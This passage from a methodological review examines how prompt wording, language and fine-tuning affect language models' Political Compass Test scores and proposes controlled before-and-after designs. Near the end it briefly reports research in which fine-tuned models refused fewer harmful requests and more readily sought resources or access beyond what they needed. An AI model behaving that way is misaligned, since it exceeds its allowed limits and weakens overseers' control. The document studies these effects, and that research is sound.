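### Whether people are any steadier

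People's answers also depend on a question's wording. Röttger and colleagues cite survey research on this by Schuman and Presser (1977) and Kalton and Schuman (1982), as well as later studies of political framing. If wording effects proved that a respondent had no opinions, almost no one would have opinions either. Röttger and colleagues reply that the instability is clearly much more extreme in language models, but they did not test any people.

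Ceron and colleagues had six students answer 50 of the policy statements, along with a paraphrase, a negation and an opposite of each. The table shows Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two sets of answers that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A consistent respondent should score close to 1 on the paraphrases and well below 0 on the negations and opposites.

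| Respondent | Paraphrase | Negation | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.52 | −0.11 | −0.17 |

The largest Llama 2 model was as consistent as the students on paraphrases, but all the models did much worse on reversed statements. The students had some advantage because they saw all the versions in one questionnaire and could remember their earlier answers. Six students are also too few to represent people in general, and the models are old. Still, the comparison suggests that "much more extreme" was true of small models, and of larger ones when the meaning was reversed, but not of every model on simple paraphrases.

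The comparison with people suggests that a model can have a real political leaning and still be sensitive to wording, but it doesn't make a shift between two scores easier to interpret. Pollsters who track opinion over time usually keep the wording fixed, assuming its effect will be about the same each time. Researchers can do the same before and after fine-tuning, but the assumption is riskier there because training can change how a model responds to the wording. "Please respond" pushed a Llama 2 base model to the right, while the chat version, which differs only in its further training, stayed on the left.

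A researcher can check the assumption by testing both versions of the model with several wordings. Suppose that, across five wordings, the social score rises by an average of one point after fine-tuning. If the five changes lie between +0.8 and +1.2, the choice of wording hardly matters. If they range from −0.6 to +2.6, a researcher who had used only one wording could have reported a large authoritarian shift, or a small libertarian one, from the same training.

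## Audits of many models: what stays the same when the prompt changes

Researchers who test many models with different prompts and in different languages keep finding most of them in the libertarian-left quadrant, even though many experiments show that changing a word or reversing a list can alter a model's answers. The test therefore probably measures something about the models, but it is harder to tell how precisely, because each group of researchers changed different parts of the prompt.

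### Twenty-six models and ten opening phrases

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested 26 models available in late 2025, from small open ones to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used the PCT and two other online questionnaires, SapplyValues and 8Values. SapplyValues has 46 statements and scores economics, authority and cultural progressivism separately, while 8Values has 70 statements and four scales. Each model answered each questionnaire ten times with the same prompt, at a temperature of 0.7. On the PCT, 25 of the 26 models had average scores in the libertarian-left quadrant. The exception, Cohere's Command R, was just outside it, with a social score of +0.6.

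To test whether wording mattered, they gave seven models each questionnaire ten times, each time with a different opening phrase adapted from Röttger and colleagues. The table shows each model's average PCT scores over the ten phrases, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Model | Economic score | Social score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −6.3 (0.23) | −6.3 (0.21) |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | −5.6 (0.40) | −5.2 (0.33) |
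| GPT-4o mini | −4.9 (0.12) | −3.5 (0.14) |
| Qwen3 235B | −4.1 (0.19) | −4.5 (0.21) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −4.0 (0.16) | −3.4 (0.19) |
| Mistral Medium | −2.5 (0.22) | −2.9 (0.25) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +3.0 (0.35) | −5.6 (0.34) |

Grok is an exception, which shows that the questionnaire doesn't push every chat model to the economic left. Its economic score is nearly nine standard deviations above zero, so a different opening phrase is very unlikely to change its quadrant.

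Sakhawat and colleagues summarise such results with *eta squared* (η²), which compares the differences between groups with the total spread of the scores:

η² = variation between the group averages / total variation

Here "variation" means the sum of squared distances from the overall average. Seven models and ten phrases give 70 scores, which can be grouped by model or by phrase. η² for models would be 1 if each model's score stayed the same across all the phrases, and 0 if all the models had the same average.

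η² was 0.969 for the economic score and 0.948 for the social score when scores were grouped by model, but only 0.005 and 0.006 when they were grouped by phrase. A table in the appendix gives somewhat different values for models (0.99 and 0.98), and the averages and standard deviations above imply about 0.99 and 0.96. All of these values for models are high, and Grok isn't the only reason, since removing it would lower the economic figure from 0.99 to about 0.96. The abstract's claim that model identity explains over 90% of the variance holds for every scale except SapplyValues' authority scale, where the appendix gives 73%.

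### What eta squared leaves out

Only the opening phrase of the prompt changed. Every PCT prompt listed the options from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", used the same letter codes, and required a single code in a fixed machine-readable format. Every prompt also told the model that it was answering a political survey for academic research. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models' answers can depend on who seems to be asking. Any such effect would be present in all 70 scores.

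The 0.5% for phrases is also a lower limit on their effect, because it counts only effects that a phrase has on all the models alike. If a phrase moves one model to the left and another to the right, as "perceive" did with GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7b, the two effects largely cancel out in the phrase's average and are counted in the remaining variation instead. That remainder is about 3% of the total on the economic axis and 5% on the social axis. Each model was tested with each phrase only once, so these effects can't be separated from sampling noise.

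More importantly for fine-tuning, η² depends on how different the models are. Across the ten phrases, a model's social score typically varied with a standard deviation of about 0.25 points. If two versions of one model varied by the same amount and their averages differed by 0.3 points, grouping their scores by version would give an η² of only about 0.27, compared with 0.96 for the seven models in the table. The sensitivity to phrasing is the same in both cases, but the seven models are several points apart. An η² above 0.90 for unrelated models therefore doesn't show that the test can detect a small change in one of them.

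The same paper suggests that other changes can affect scores more than the opening phrase does. In the main audit, where models wrote out their answers, the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model scored −3.7 on the economic axis and −3.9 on the social axis. When Sakhawat and colleagues instead took the answer code with the highest probability, in a separate comparison, the same model scored −1.0 and −1.3. Its scores shifted by more than two and a half points on each axis but stayed in the same quadrant.

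Both the ten repeated runs and the ten runs with different phrases included Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its averages were about 1.0 points further left and 0.7 points more libertarian with the phrases, a larger difference than sampling noise would explain. Oddly, its scores varied less across ten different phrases than across ten identical prompts. Something else may have changed between the two sets of runs, such as the version behind the model's name, so adding a phrase didn't necessarily cause the difference.

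### Changing eight things at once

Debevc and colleagues tested fewer models but changed much more of the prompt. They varied eight factors, which were the language (14 of them), any added context, the wording of the instruction, whether the question or the options came first, the type of answer label, the arrangement of the options, and the length and wording of any assigned political role. These factors give 134,400 possible set-ups for each role. They sampled 300 using Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the sample evenly over the settings of each factor, so each language appears about 21 times in every 300 set-ups.

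They then split the variance of a model's score into two parts:

Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s])

C is the score on one axis, s is a set-up, and E means an average. In words, the total variance equals the average variance within a set-up plus the variance between the averages of different set-ups. The variance within a set-up is sampling noise, which arises because a model gives some probability to more than one answer. The variance between set-ups is prompt sensitivity, which they divide further:

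Var(E[C | s]) ≈ σ²(language) + σ²(instruction) + … + σ²(rest)

The rest includes combined effects, such as an instruction that matters only in Persian. Testing 300 of the many possible set-ups isn't enough to separate all of these effects.

For example, suppose there are only two set-ups, with average social scores of −3 and −5, and single runs vary around each average with a standard deviation of one point. The variance within set-ups is 1. Each set-up's average is one point from the overall average of −4, so the variance between set-ups is also 1. The total variance is 2, a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. A researcher who used only one set-up would see a standard deviation of 1 and miss the other half of the variance.

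Debevc and colleagues report each factor's effect as a standard deviation in points on the map rather than as a percentage of the variance. Language had one of the largest effects, often 0.5 to 0.8 points, and Slovenian or Persian could move a score as much as French or German did. They also describe the instruction's wording and the answer format as important. The order of the options generally mattered less, although it noticeably affected some results on the social axis. The numerical precision at which they ran the models mattered least.

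The formula adds variances, so a large factor counts for more than these figures may suggest. A factor with a standard deviation of 0.6 points contributes four times as much variance as one with 0.3 points. Changing the language alone moved scores about two or three times as far as the ten opening phrases did in the audit by Sakhawat and colleagues, although the two research groups tested mostly different models.

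Sampling noise was larger on the economic axis, but the unexplained part of prompt sensitivity was smaller there. These differences roughly offset each other, so total variance was similar on both axes.

### Twenty runs of one prompt

The formula also helps interpret audits that repeat a single prompt. *Stability and Political Orientation of International LLMs* (Hanna and Hanna, 2026) gave 11 models the test in French, 20 times each. The prompt contained all 62 statements, required exactly 62 numbered answers, and told the model not to reply as a neutral observer. Claude refused to answer this prompt, so it has no score.

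For most models, the average score settled within five to ten runs. Llama 3.1 took longer, and the two older Llama versions varied the most. Differences between models accounted for 75% of the variance in economic scores and 82% in social scores. Nearly all the models scored in the libertarian-left quadrant.

All of this concerns sampling noise. If single runs have a standard deviation of one point, the average of 20 runs has a standard deviation of only 1/√20, or about 0.22 points. But any effect of the French wording or the strict instructions is present in all 20 runs, so averaging doesn't reduce it. In the example with two set-ups, 20 runs of one prompt would give a precise estimate of −3, one point away from the overall average. Hanna and Hanna warn that the language or the prompt may have caused some of the political orientation they measured. Some of the chat websites they used chose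 the model version automatically, so some models' runs may not all come from one version.

Their results for individual propositions suggest one reason the quadrant is so stable. All the models gave identical answers to ten propositions. Every model strongly disagreed, for example, that people with serious hereditary disabilities should not be allowed to reproduce. Answers varied most on subjects such as taxation, protectionism and multiculturalism. If a model gave the most libertarian answer to ten social propositions and answered the rest at random, its expected social score would be about −2.4. Some of the agreement between audits may therefore come from propositions that almost any commercial chat model would reject.

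### A stable quadrant and an unstable coordinate

Suppose a model's social scores across reasonable set-ups follow a bell curve with a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of one point. Almost no set-up would put the model on the authoritarian side of the map, but two set-ups picked at random would differ by more than a point nearly half the time. One audit could report −4.2 and another −5.6, and both would correctly place the model on the libertarian side.

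A model near the centre is more likely to change quadrant when the prompt changes. If its average social score were −1, about one set-up in six would give a positive score. A fine-tuned model that has moved from −5 to −1 could therefore appear to have crossed into the authoritarian half only because of the prompt the researcher chose.

This is why the audits are consistent with each other and with the experiments on wording. GPT-3.5's score could move by about three points across ten opening questions and stay in the same quadrant. Sakhawat and colleagues tested seven models with ten phrases, and the models were far enough apart that model identity explained most of the variance, even though some pairs differed by only a few tenths of a point.

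Telling a model to take a political role changes its scores much more than even a change of language does. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model that Debevc and colleagues tested had an average economic score of −2.7 without a role, +6.9 when told to favour laissez-faire capitalism, and −7.4 when told to be a Marxist. The scores wouldn't differ like this if the test measured only answering habits, so this is good evidence that larger models respond to the content of the propositions.

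### Whether other tests agree

If the PCT measures a political leaning, other tests should find it too. Sakhawat and colleagues note that Rozado gave 11 tests to 24 chat models and frequently got left-of-centre results. This agreement makes it unlikely that a quirk in one test's scoring formula explains the leaning. But most such tests use the same kind of format, which could skew their results in similar ways.

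In the audit of 26 models, economic scores on the PCT correlated at 0.92 with those on 8Values and at 0.91 with those on SapplyValues. Models further left on the PCT were nearly always further left on the other two questionnaires.

The social axis did much worse. Its correlation with SapplyValues' authority scale was only 0.03, while its correlation with the scale for cultural progressivism was 0.72 in the expected direction. Sakhawat and colleagues conclude that, for language models, the PCT's social axis reflects cultural values more than attitudes to authority. This conclusion calls for some caution because most of the authority scores varied little, which makes it harder for any other scale to correlate with them. All the models were within 2.6 points of each other except Grok 4, which scored far lower. Grok 4's score doesn't explain the weak correlation, though, since leaving it out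 makes the correlation slightly negative (about −0.2).

The role experiments had a similar problem. When Debevc and colleagues told models to answer as supporters of the authoritarian left, 74% of the economic answers were left-wing, but only 48% of the social answers were authoritarian (leaving out the smallest model, which ignored all roles). Guessing would give 50%. Refusals don't explain this, since a search found refusal phrases in only 0.04% of the models' explanations for the social propositions. In one case, the largest Gemma 3 model played its role by rejecting racial superiority in the name of socialist equality, but the PCT counts that rejection as a libertarian answer.

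It isn't clear whether the models couldn't play the role or the questionnaire reflects a narrow view of what an authoritarian socialist believes. Either way, a higher social score alone isn't enough to call a model more authoritarian, because the model might only have become more conservative about culture.

Parliamentary votes offer a check without a questionnaire. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) had mostly small or older models vote on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions. They used only the part of each motion that proposes an action, to keep out persuasive language. To place the models on a map, they worked out a formula that predicts experts' ratings of a party from its votes, then applied it to the models' votes. When they left out one party at a time, the formula recovered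 at least 81% of the variation in the ratings.

The models were economically centre-left in all three countries, and Chen and colleagues report that the patterns held when they paraphrased the prompts. The results match the PCT less closely on social questions. In the Netherlands, the models scored about 5 or 6 on a scale where 10 is the most traditional and authoritarian, which put them closer to the Christian Democrats than to the progressive parties, which scored about 1 or 2.

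As on the PCT, a position near the middle may mean little, because the formula also gives a position, quite possibly a central one, to a model that votes without much regard for the motion. In the Spanish results, the models lie along a nearly straight line, as one would expect if they differed mainly in how often they voted in favour. The votes are therefore better evidence for the economic lean than for the social one.

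There is less evidence that questionnaire scores predict what models do in other tasks. Sakhawat and colleagues had their 26 models rate the political slant of 1,063 news articles and found no significant relationship between a model's economic score and its errors on right-leaning articles. With only 26 models, they could have missed a moderate relationship. Assigning political roles moved questionnaire scores by several points, but Debevc and colleagues found that it had only a modest effect on how models classified hate speech.

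### Whether larger and newer models are steadier

Larger models' scores often vary less when a researcher repeats the same prompt. The table shows the standard deviation of PCT scores across ten identical runs in the audit by Sakhawat and colleagues, in points that combine both axes.

| Family | Largest tested | Middle | Smallest tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.32 | 0.63 (mini) | 0.86 (nano) |
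| GPT-4.1 | 0.21 | 0.25 (mini) | 0.82 (nano) |
| Llama 3 | 0.41 (70 billion) | – | 0.97 (8 billion) |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.02 (Pro) | – | 0.80 (Flash) |

Gemini is an exception to the pattern, and GPT-5 was no steadier than the older GPT-4.1. Newer versions of Llama did vary less than older ones, both in this audit and in the French one. But all of these results measure sampling noise.

There is less evidence that prompt sensitivity has fallen. The seven models tested with ten opening phrases varied much less than GPT-3.5 did with similar phrases in Röttger and colleagues' experiments. This probably reflects some real progress, but it may also reflect the longer fixed instructions around the phrase. In the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, Debevc and colleagues found that assigned roles moved larger models further, which makes them easier to measure. Language, instructions and option order still had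 effects.

A model's scores can also be steady from run to run and still differ from the next version's. Hanna and Hanna found that Grok 4.2's scores differed significantly from Grok 4.1's on both axes and were slightly closer to the centre. They can't say whether the cause was new training data, changes to the later stages of training or something else.

Comparing Llama 3 before and after chat training shows how misleading such a difference can be. Sakhawat and colleagues took each version's most probable answer code.

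| Model | Base model (economic, social) | Chat model (economic, social) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | −0.6, −4.6 | −1.0, −1.3 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | −0.5, −4.3 | −4.2, −2.7 |

The smaller chat model scored 3.3 points more authoritarian than its base model, and the larger one scored 1.6 points more. Both base models scored near zero on the economic axis and about 4.4 points from the centre on the social axis, which is almost exactly where a model can land by giving the same extreme answer to every proposition. They may have chosen one code nearly every time. If so, their scores did not reflect libertarian views, and the chat models scored higher on the social axis because they had begun to respond to the propositions.

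## Fine-tuning on neutral text, and what a before-and-after comparison can show

Chat training is supposed to change how a model answers questions, so it is no surprise that Llama 3's PCT scores changed with it. But if even training on film reviews or mathematics problems moves a model's score, a researcher who trains a model on political text can't assume that the text's politics caused any shift in its score.

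Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, ran such an experiment on four small chat models: Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion), Falcon 3 (7 billion) and Gemma 3 (4 billion). They trained a separate copy of each model on each of eight datasets. The datasets form four pairs, each with one political dataset and one *control dataset* of text chosen to have no political content.

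| Task | Control dataset | Political dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Film reviews, labelled positive or negative | News articles, labelled left, centre or right |
| Summarisation | Scientific papers | News stories about politics |
| Conversation | General chat | US voters' chats with language models about politics |
| Question answering | Mathematics problems | Political question-and-answer sessions |

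Kamal and colleagues used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They then gave the PCT to the starting models and the trained copies, using ten opening phrases from Röttger and colleagues and eight combinations of decoding settings, such as temperature. Testing four models in nine versions each, with ten phrases and eight combinations of settings, should have given 2,880 results. They obtained 2,693 because some trained copies failed to answer some propositions, and they discarded any test with a missing answer.

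### How far the scores moved

Fine-tuning on control data significantly changed the social score in 75% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model, and fine-tuning on political data did so about as often. The economic score changed significantly in 25% to 100% of tasks with control data and in 50% to 100% with political data. Kamal and colleagues conclude that a model's scores change regardless of the training text's content.

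A statistically significant shift can still be too small to matter, so the sizes of the shifts in the paper's appendix are more informative. The table gives the average change in the social score, first for the control dataset and then for the political one.

| Model | Classification | Summarisation | Conversation | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | +0.35, −2.00 | −0.44, −1.75 | −0.90, −2.03 | +0.12, +0.29 |
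| Llama 3 | +1.39, −0.20 | +0.94, +0.47 | −0.77, +1.48 | −0.72, +1.57 |
| Falcon 3 | +0.32, +0.09 | +0.39, +0.26 | +0.75, +1.80 | +0.33, +0.80 |
| Mistral | +0.66, −0.93 | −2.24, −0.94 | −2.10, +0.54 | not listed |

Kamal and colleagues don't state which score they subtracted from which, so a plus sign could mean more authoritarian or more libertarian. Opposite signs still mean opposite directions.

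Fine-tuning on control data moved the social score by an average of 0.83 points, ignoring direction, and fine-tuning on political data moved it by 1.01. The economic score moved by an average of 1.26 points with control data and 1.24 with political data. The two largest economic shifts, of 4.3 and 3.9 points, came from training Mistral on scientific papers and on general chat.

Of the 15 control shifts on the social axis, nine were positive and six were negative. Llama 3 moved in one direction after training on film reviews and scientific papers, and in the other after general chat and mathematics. Falcon moved in the same direction after all eight datasets. So the experiment doesn't show that neutral training generally makes models more authoritarian, or provide a standard amount to subtract from other researchers' results.

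Mistral's large economic shifts were probably towards the centre. An older version already scored between −3.6 and −6.0 in Röttger and colleagues' experiment, and moving another 4.3 points left would have taken it to about −8 or beyond. If the economic shifts were towards the centre, the signs of the reported changes imply that its social score rose by about two points after the same two datasets, probably also towards the centre. A model that had started to ignore the propositions would also move towards the centre.

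The percentages of significant shifts also depend on the threshold. Kamal and colleagues mention a significance level of 0.01, but their percentages fit only a level of 0.05. On the social axis, 14 of the 15 listed control shifts and 11 of the 15 political ones are significant at 0.05. At 0.01, 10 control shifts and 11 political ones are significant. At either threshold, control data moved the social score significantly about as often as political data did.

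### Whether the politics of the text made a difference

Two kinds of text can cause equally many significant shifts and still have different effects, so the two trained copies have to be compared with each other. The appendix includes this comparison, and it counts against the claim that political and neutral text have the same effect. The social scores of the politically trained copy and its control differ significantly (at the 0.05 level) in 13 of the 15 pairs. The average gap is 1.26 points, larger than either copy's average distance from the starting model. In the classification task, the gap had the same direction in all four models.

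The datasets in a pair also differ in length, tone and format, so a difference in scores between models trained on them may not be caused by politics. When copies of the same model are trained on two different control datasets, their social scores differ by 0.93 points on average. The gap is 2.9 points between Mistral trained on film reviews and Mistral trained on scientific papers, though neither dataset is political.

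The political datasets also have no common slant. The news articles come from the left, centre and right, and the model only learns to label them. Such text gives little reason to expect every model to move in one direction, so the lack of a consistent pattern doesn't show what slanted text would do. In Rozado's *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, by contrast, a model trained on right-leaning text moved to the right on four political tests, and *PoliTune* (2024) reports PCT scores that moved left or right with the slant of the data.

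The control datasets may not be neutral in every relevant way either. A model trained to label film reviews as positive or negative has practised giving short verdicts on other people's statements, which is close to what the PCT requires. Text can also have an unintended slant. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on economics answers they had written to be balanced, and its answers on other subjects still moved to the right. Its answers to questions with no political content, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) suggests that neutral training data may be unattainable, and recommends documenting what the data contain.

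Kamal and colleagues' results show that training on non-political text can also shift a model's PCT score. A researcher who reports only that a model's score moved after training on political text therefore hasn't shown that the political content caused the shift. But the results don't show that every shift is an artefact, and political content may still cause some of them.

### How much evidence 2,693 results provide

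Many of the 2,693 results are nearly identical. Two of the three decoding settings (the temperature and the number of candidate words considered at each step) had almost no effect on the starting models' PCT scores. If only the third setting matters, the eight results for each opening phrase are two distinct results, each counted four times. A test that treats all eight as independent will then underestimate the standard error by a factor of two (√4).

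Falcon's control shifts of about 0.3 points might not be significant after that correction, while the shifts of two points or more almost certainly would be. But the test also ignores that the starting model and the trained copies answered the same ten phrases, and ignoring this pairing usually makes a test too cautious.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for both problems, which pair two models' answers question by question and group related results. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for such methods, standard errors that account for repeated sampling of the same question can be more than three times as large as the usual ones.

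A bigger limitation is that Kamal and colleagues trained only one copy per model and dataset. Training involves chance, such as the order of the examples, so a second copy might have had a different PCT score. They considered extra copies unnecessary because three copies of each model, trained on the scientific papers with different random seeds, wrote summaries of similar quality. But summaries of similar quality don't guarantee similar PCT answers, and Falcon's summaries did differ in quality. One copy scored 0.20 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference text, and the other two scored 0.48 and 0.46. All the other fine-tuning used the seed of the low-scoring copy.

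The 187 discarded tests came from trained copies that could not complete the questionnaire, so the comparison leaves out cases where training disrupted the answers most.

The direction of a shift can also depend on the numerical precision at which a model is trained. Kamal and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model both at full precision and in the compressed four-bit form they had used for the larger models. After training on film reviews, the social score changed by +3.8 points in the compressed model and −4.1 in the full one. After training on scientific papers, the changes were +1.5 and −4.3. They describe the results as consistent because fine-tuning had significant effects in both forms, but with each dataset the two forms moved in opposite directions on the social score.

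In the full-precision model, all six datasets moved the social score in the same direction, by between 3.3 and 5.6 points. Giving the same extreme answer to every proposition shifts that score by about 4.4 points. One possible explanation is therefore that any training, whatever the text, made the model start or stop answering this way. The individual answers would show whether that happened.

### When an error cancels out

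A before-and-after comparison can work even if the test is inaccurate. A kitchen scale that reads 50 grams too high still shows correctly how much flour someone has added, because both readings contain the same error. For the PCT:

change in score = change in position + (error after − error before)

The position is the score the model would get if only the content of the propositions affected its answers, and the error is the effect of everything else. If a habit of choosing the last option adds half a point both before and after training, it cancels out in the difference between the two scores.

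Kaplan (2026) makes the same argument about LLM judges in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. A biased judge can still detect a change in a model, as long as its biases are the same both times and it is sensitive to that particular change.

The argument fails if fine-tuning changes the error, and there is good evidence that it often does. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) trained three small chat models on 9,600 questions with short factual answers, drawn from biomedical articles or from documents on energy and engineering. On an instruction-following test, the models' typical replies shrank from 190 words to 20, and their accuracy fell by 45 percentage points. On a set of reasoning problems, the share of answers the scoring program couldn't read rose from 6% to 45%. Yet their accuracy changed by only 0.4 points on a multiple-choice exam,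 which Shi and colleagues scored from the probabilities the models gave to the options.

The same training can therefore disrupt a model's written answers while leaving its option probabilities almost unchanged. A researcher might find a large shift in the PCT answers when reading them from the text, but almost none when reading them from the probabilities.

Kamal and colleagues expected LoRA to leave political leanings unchanged because it changes so little of the model. Shi and colleagues found that it reduced the average loss of general ability from 28 to 14 points, which is still considerable. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), models trained with LoRA followed instructions about as well as models with all their weights retrained. In a single trial in the same paper, with one model and one dataset, keeping the learning rate constant instead of lowering it towards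 the end reduced the instruction-following score from 0.39 to 0.15. A control copy should therefore have the same training schedule as the politically trained one, as well as a similar amount of text.

Fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to refuse. Kaplan trained two models on correct medical advice, and both then refused fewer harmful requests. Refusal rates fell by 19 percentage points for Llama 3.1 and 31 for Qwen 3.5 with its reasoning switched off, though Kaplan hadn't planned this comparison. If training has a similar effect on political questions, the scores before and after will cover different propositions.

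Fine-tuning may also change a model's tendency to favor certain answer positions or labels, since a few worked examples in the prompt were enough to change it in experiments by Zheng and colleagues. Newer models still have this tendency. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), the accuracy of a Qwen 3 model with 1.7 billion parameters fell by 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from A to B. Adding five worked examples to the prompt made the bias worse in several models, including the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2.

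### Ten repeats and ten rewordings

Researchers often repeat a test and report a confidence interval, which can make a shift look better established than it is. Suppose a researcher gives a model the PCT ten times with one prompt, and its social score averages −4.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard error is 0.3/√10, or about 0.095, and the 95% interval for ten results is 2.26 times that, or about 0.2 points, either side of the average. After fine-tuning, the average is −3.0 with the same standard deviation. The 95% interval for the one-point shift is about 0.3 points either side, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

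But this interval covers only the variation between repeats of one prompt. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, rewording the opening question moved GPT-3.5's social score by as much as 2.5 points, about 12 times the interval's half-width of 0.2. If the researcher had worded the question differently before and after training, that difference alone could account for the whole shift.

Using the same wording both times removes the part of its effect that the two versions of the model share. What remains is

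shift with one wording = average shift over all wordings + d

where d is the extra effect that this wording has on the trained copy. Statisticians call this an *interaction* between the prompt and the fine-tuning. Suppose that d varies from wording to wording with a standard deviation of one point. The researcher's measured shift of one point then fits an average shift of anything from about −1 to +3. More runs of the same prompt would hardly narrow that range.

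If she instead used ten different wordings once each on both versions, she would still run the test 20 times, and the ten shifts would have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. The 95% interval would extend about 0.8 points either side of the average, so if the average shift were one point, the interval would just exclude zero. This interval is wider, but she can use it to judge whether the model moved regardless of how somebody phrases the question.

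Kamal and colleagues tested whether prompting and fine-tuning interact. The interaction was significant on both axes for Mistral (p = 0.0004 for the social score and 0.002 for the economic score) and Gemma (p = 0.02 and 0.000007). Llama 3 and Falcon showed no significant interaction, although Llama 3's economic result was borderline (p = 0.051). The paper's general claim of an interaction therefore holds for two of the four models.

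Wording and fine-tuning may interact even for Llama 3 and Falcon. Kamal and colleagues pooled the copies across all eight training datasets, so a wording that raised the score after training on film reviews and lowered it after training on mathematics might have shown no overall effect. A researcher can't tell in advance whether her model resembles Falcon or Mistral, so there is good reason to use several wordings for any model.

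### Training on matched or mirrored text

If the error changes during training, a control copy can help estimate the change. Subtracting the control's shift from the political copy's shift removes whatever the training did to both. This works only if the two datasets change the model's answering habits equally, and Kamal and colleagues' pairs are too dissimilar to rely on that. Kaplan's two datasets were more closely matched, with one giving harmful and the other correct medical advice in answer to the same 6,000 questions. Both copies received the same amount of training, and Kaplan measured the effect of the harmful advice by comparing the copies with each other instead of with the original model.

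For political text, a researcher can train one copy on right-leaning answers and another on left-leaning answers to the same questions. If the two slants are about equally strong, the shifts separate into two parts:

common part = (shift after right-leaning text + shift after left-leaning text) / 2

political part = (shift after right-leaning text − shift after left-leaning text) / 2

In another constructed example, a model's economic score rises by three points after fine-tuning on right-leaning text and by one point after fine-tuning on left-leaning text. The effect common to both is two points, and the effect of the text's politics is one point in either direction. Someone who had fine-tuned only on the right-leaning text would have attributed all three points to its politics.

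*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) gives a real case in which the common part dominated. Terry trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to name sports teams from the American South as its favourites, and another to name teams from coastal states. Terry expected the Southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal.

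Both copies' answers to nine political questions changed considerably, but mostly in the same way. Their answers showed more support than the original model's for the right to bear arms, a conservative position in the United States, and for abortion, a liberal one. Someone who tested only one copy could have attributed its changes to the politics of its region. Terry suggests two other explanations. The training examples all directly answered a question about a favourite team, so the copies may have learned to give opinions, which the original model usually avoided. The copies may also have become less coherent, since they often gave contradictory or nonsensical answers when asked to explain a rating.

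Graham and colleagues used the mirrored design with economics. Training GPT-4.1 on right-leaning and left-leaning answers moved it in opposite directions on unrelated political subjects, so a general effect of training can't account for the whole result. The shifts were smaller when they rewrote the same answers in the tone of an ordinary chat assistant, which means some of the effect came from the style of the text rather than its economic content.

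### When the score doesn't move

An unchanged score doesn't prove that training had no effect on the model's politics. A real political change and a change in answering habits can offset each other, and a test with few questions can miss a moderate shift. Kaplan addresses the second problem by reporting how large a change could have gone undetected when the result is null.

Testing a model only with step-by-step reasoning switched on can also hide a change. Kaplan trained Qwen 3.5 on advice that was 75% harmful, then asked whether it would take opportunities to gain more resources or access than it needed. With reasoning switched off, the share of acceptable answers was 30 percentage points lower than after training on correct advice. With reasoning on, it was only 1.2 points lower, which is within the noise. The questions were not political, but the result is a reason to give the PCT to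 a reasoning model in both settings before reporting that fine-tuning had no effect.

### Rival explanations and their checks

The table lists the main ways fine-tuning can change a PCT score without causing the change in political position that a researcher wants to claim. Each check applies to both the starting model and the fine-tuned copy.

| Rival explanation | What may have happened | Check that would exclude it |
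|---|---|---|
| More valid answers | The trained copy answers propositions that the starting model declined | Report the share of valid answers without a forcing instruction, and rescore both versions on the propositions that both answered |
| Position habits | The trained copy more often picks an option for its place or label | Reverse the options and, separately, the labels; the shift should appear in every arrangement, not only in the average |
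| Acquiescence | The trained copy agrees, or disagrees, more often with any statement | Add an opposite for each proposition; agreement with the two should move in opposite directions |
| Guessing | The trained copy pays less attention to the propositions, and its score drifts to the centre | Test whether its answers stay the same across repeats and paraphrases, and whether they change as expected when it is told to take a political role |
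| Prompt interaction | The shift depends on one wording of the request | Use about ten wordings, and base the interval on the differences between them |
| Imitation of a style | The trained copy has adopted the voice of its training text | Train a control copy on text with the same format and tone but different politics |

The check for acquiescence should look for a tendency to disagree as well as a tendency to agree. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* tested five models on English questions about legal texts, first with two named options and then as yes-or-no questions. All five gave the negative answer more often in the yes-or-no version, by 31% to 203%. Four also said "no" more often when asked whether they disagreed, where "no" means agreement. So a model can favor a particular word regardless of what it means, and a researcher who looks only for excessive agreement would miss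 this.

Imitation of a style is the hardest explanation to separate from a real change. A copy of the model trained on stern newspaper editorials may give stern answers about crime because it has learned to write like them. Few people would call it more authoritarian if it does so only on the questionnaire, but the distinction between style and politics matters less if it also gives sterner advice to a user whose teenager has been caught shoplifting.

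Most of these checks require little extra computation. Testing the 62 propositions and their opposites with two option orders and ten wordings takes 2,480 prompts per version of a model. With three training runs on the political text, three on the control, and the starting model, the total is 17,360. Kamal and colleagues' design already required 14,880 prompts for each model and pair of datasets, because they tried every phrase with eight decoding settings. Using a single setting would offset nearly all the extra prompts, so the main additional work would be training six copies instead of two.

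## Fine-tuned models reported as more authoritarian or partisan on questionnaires

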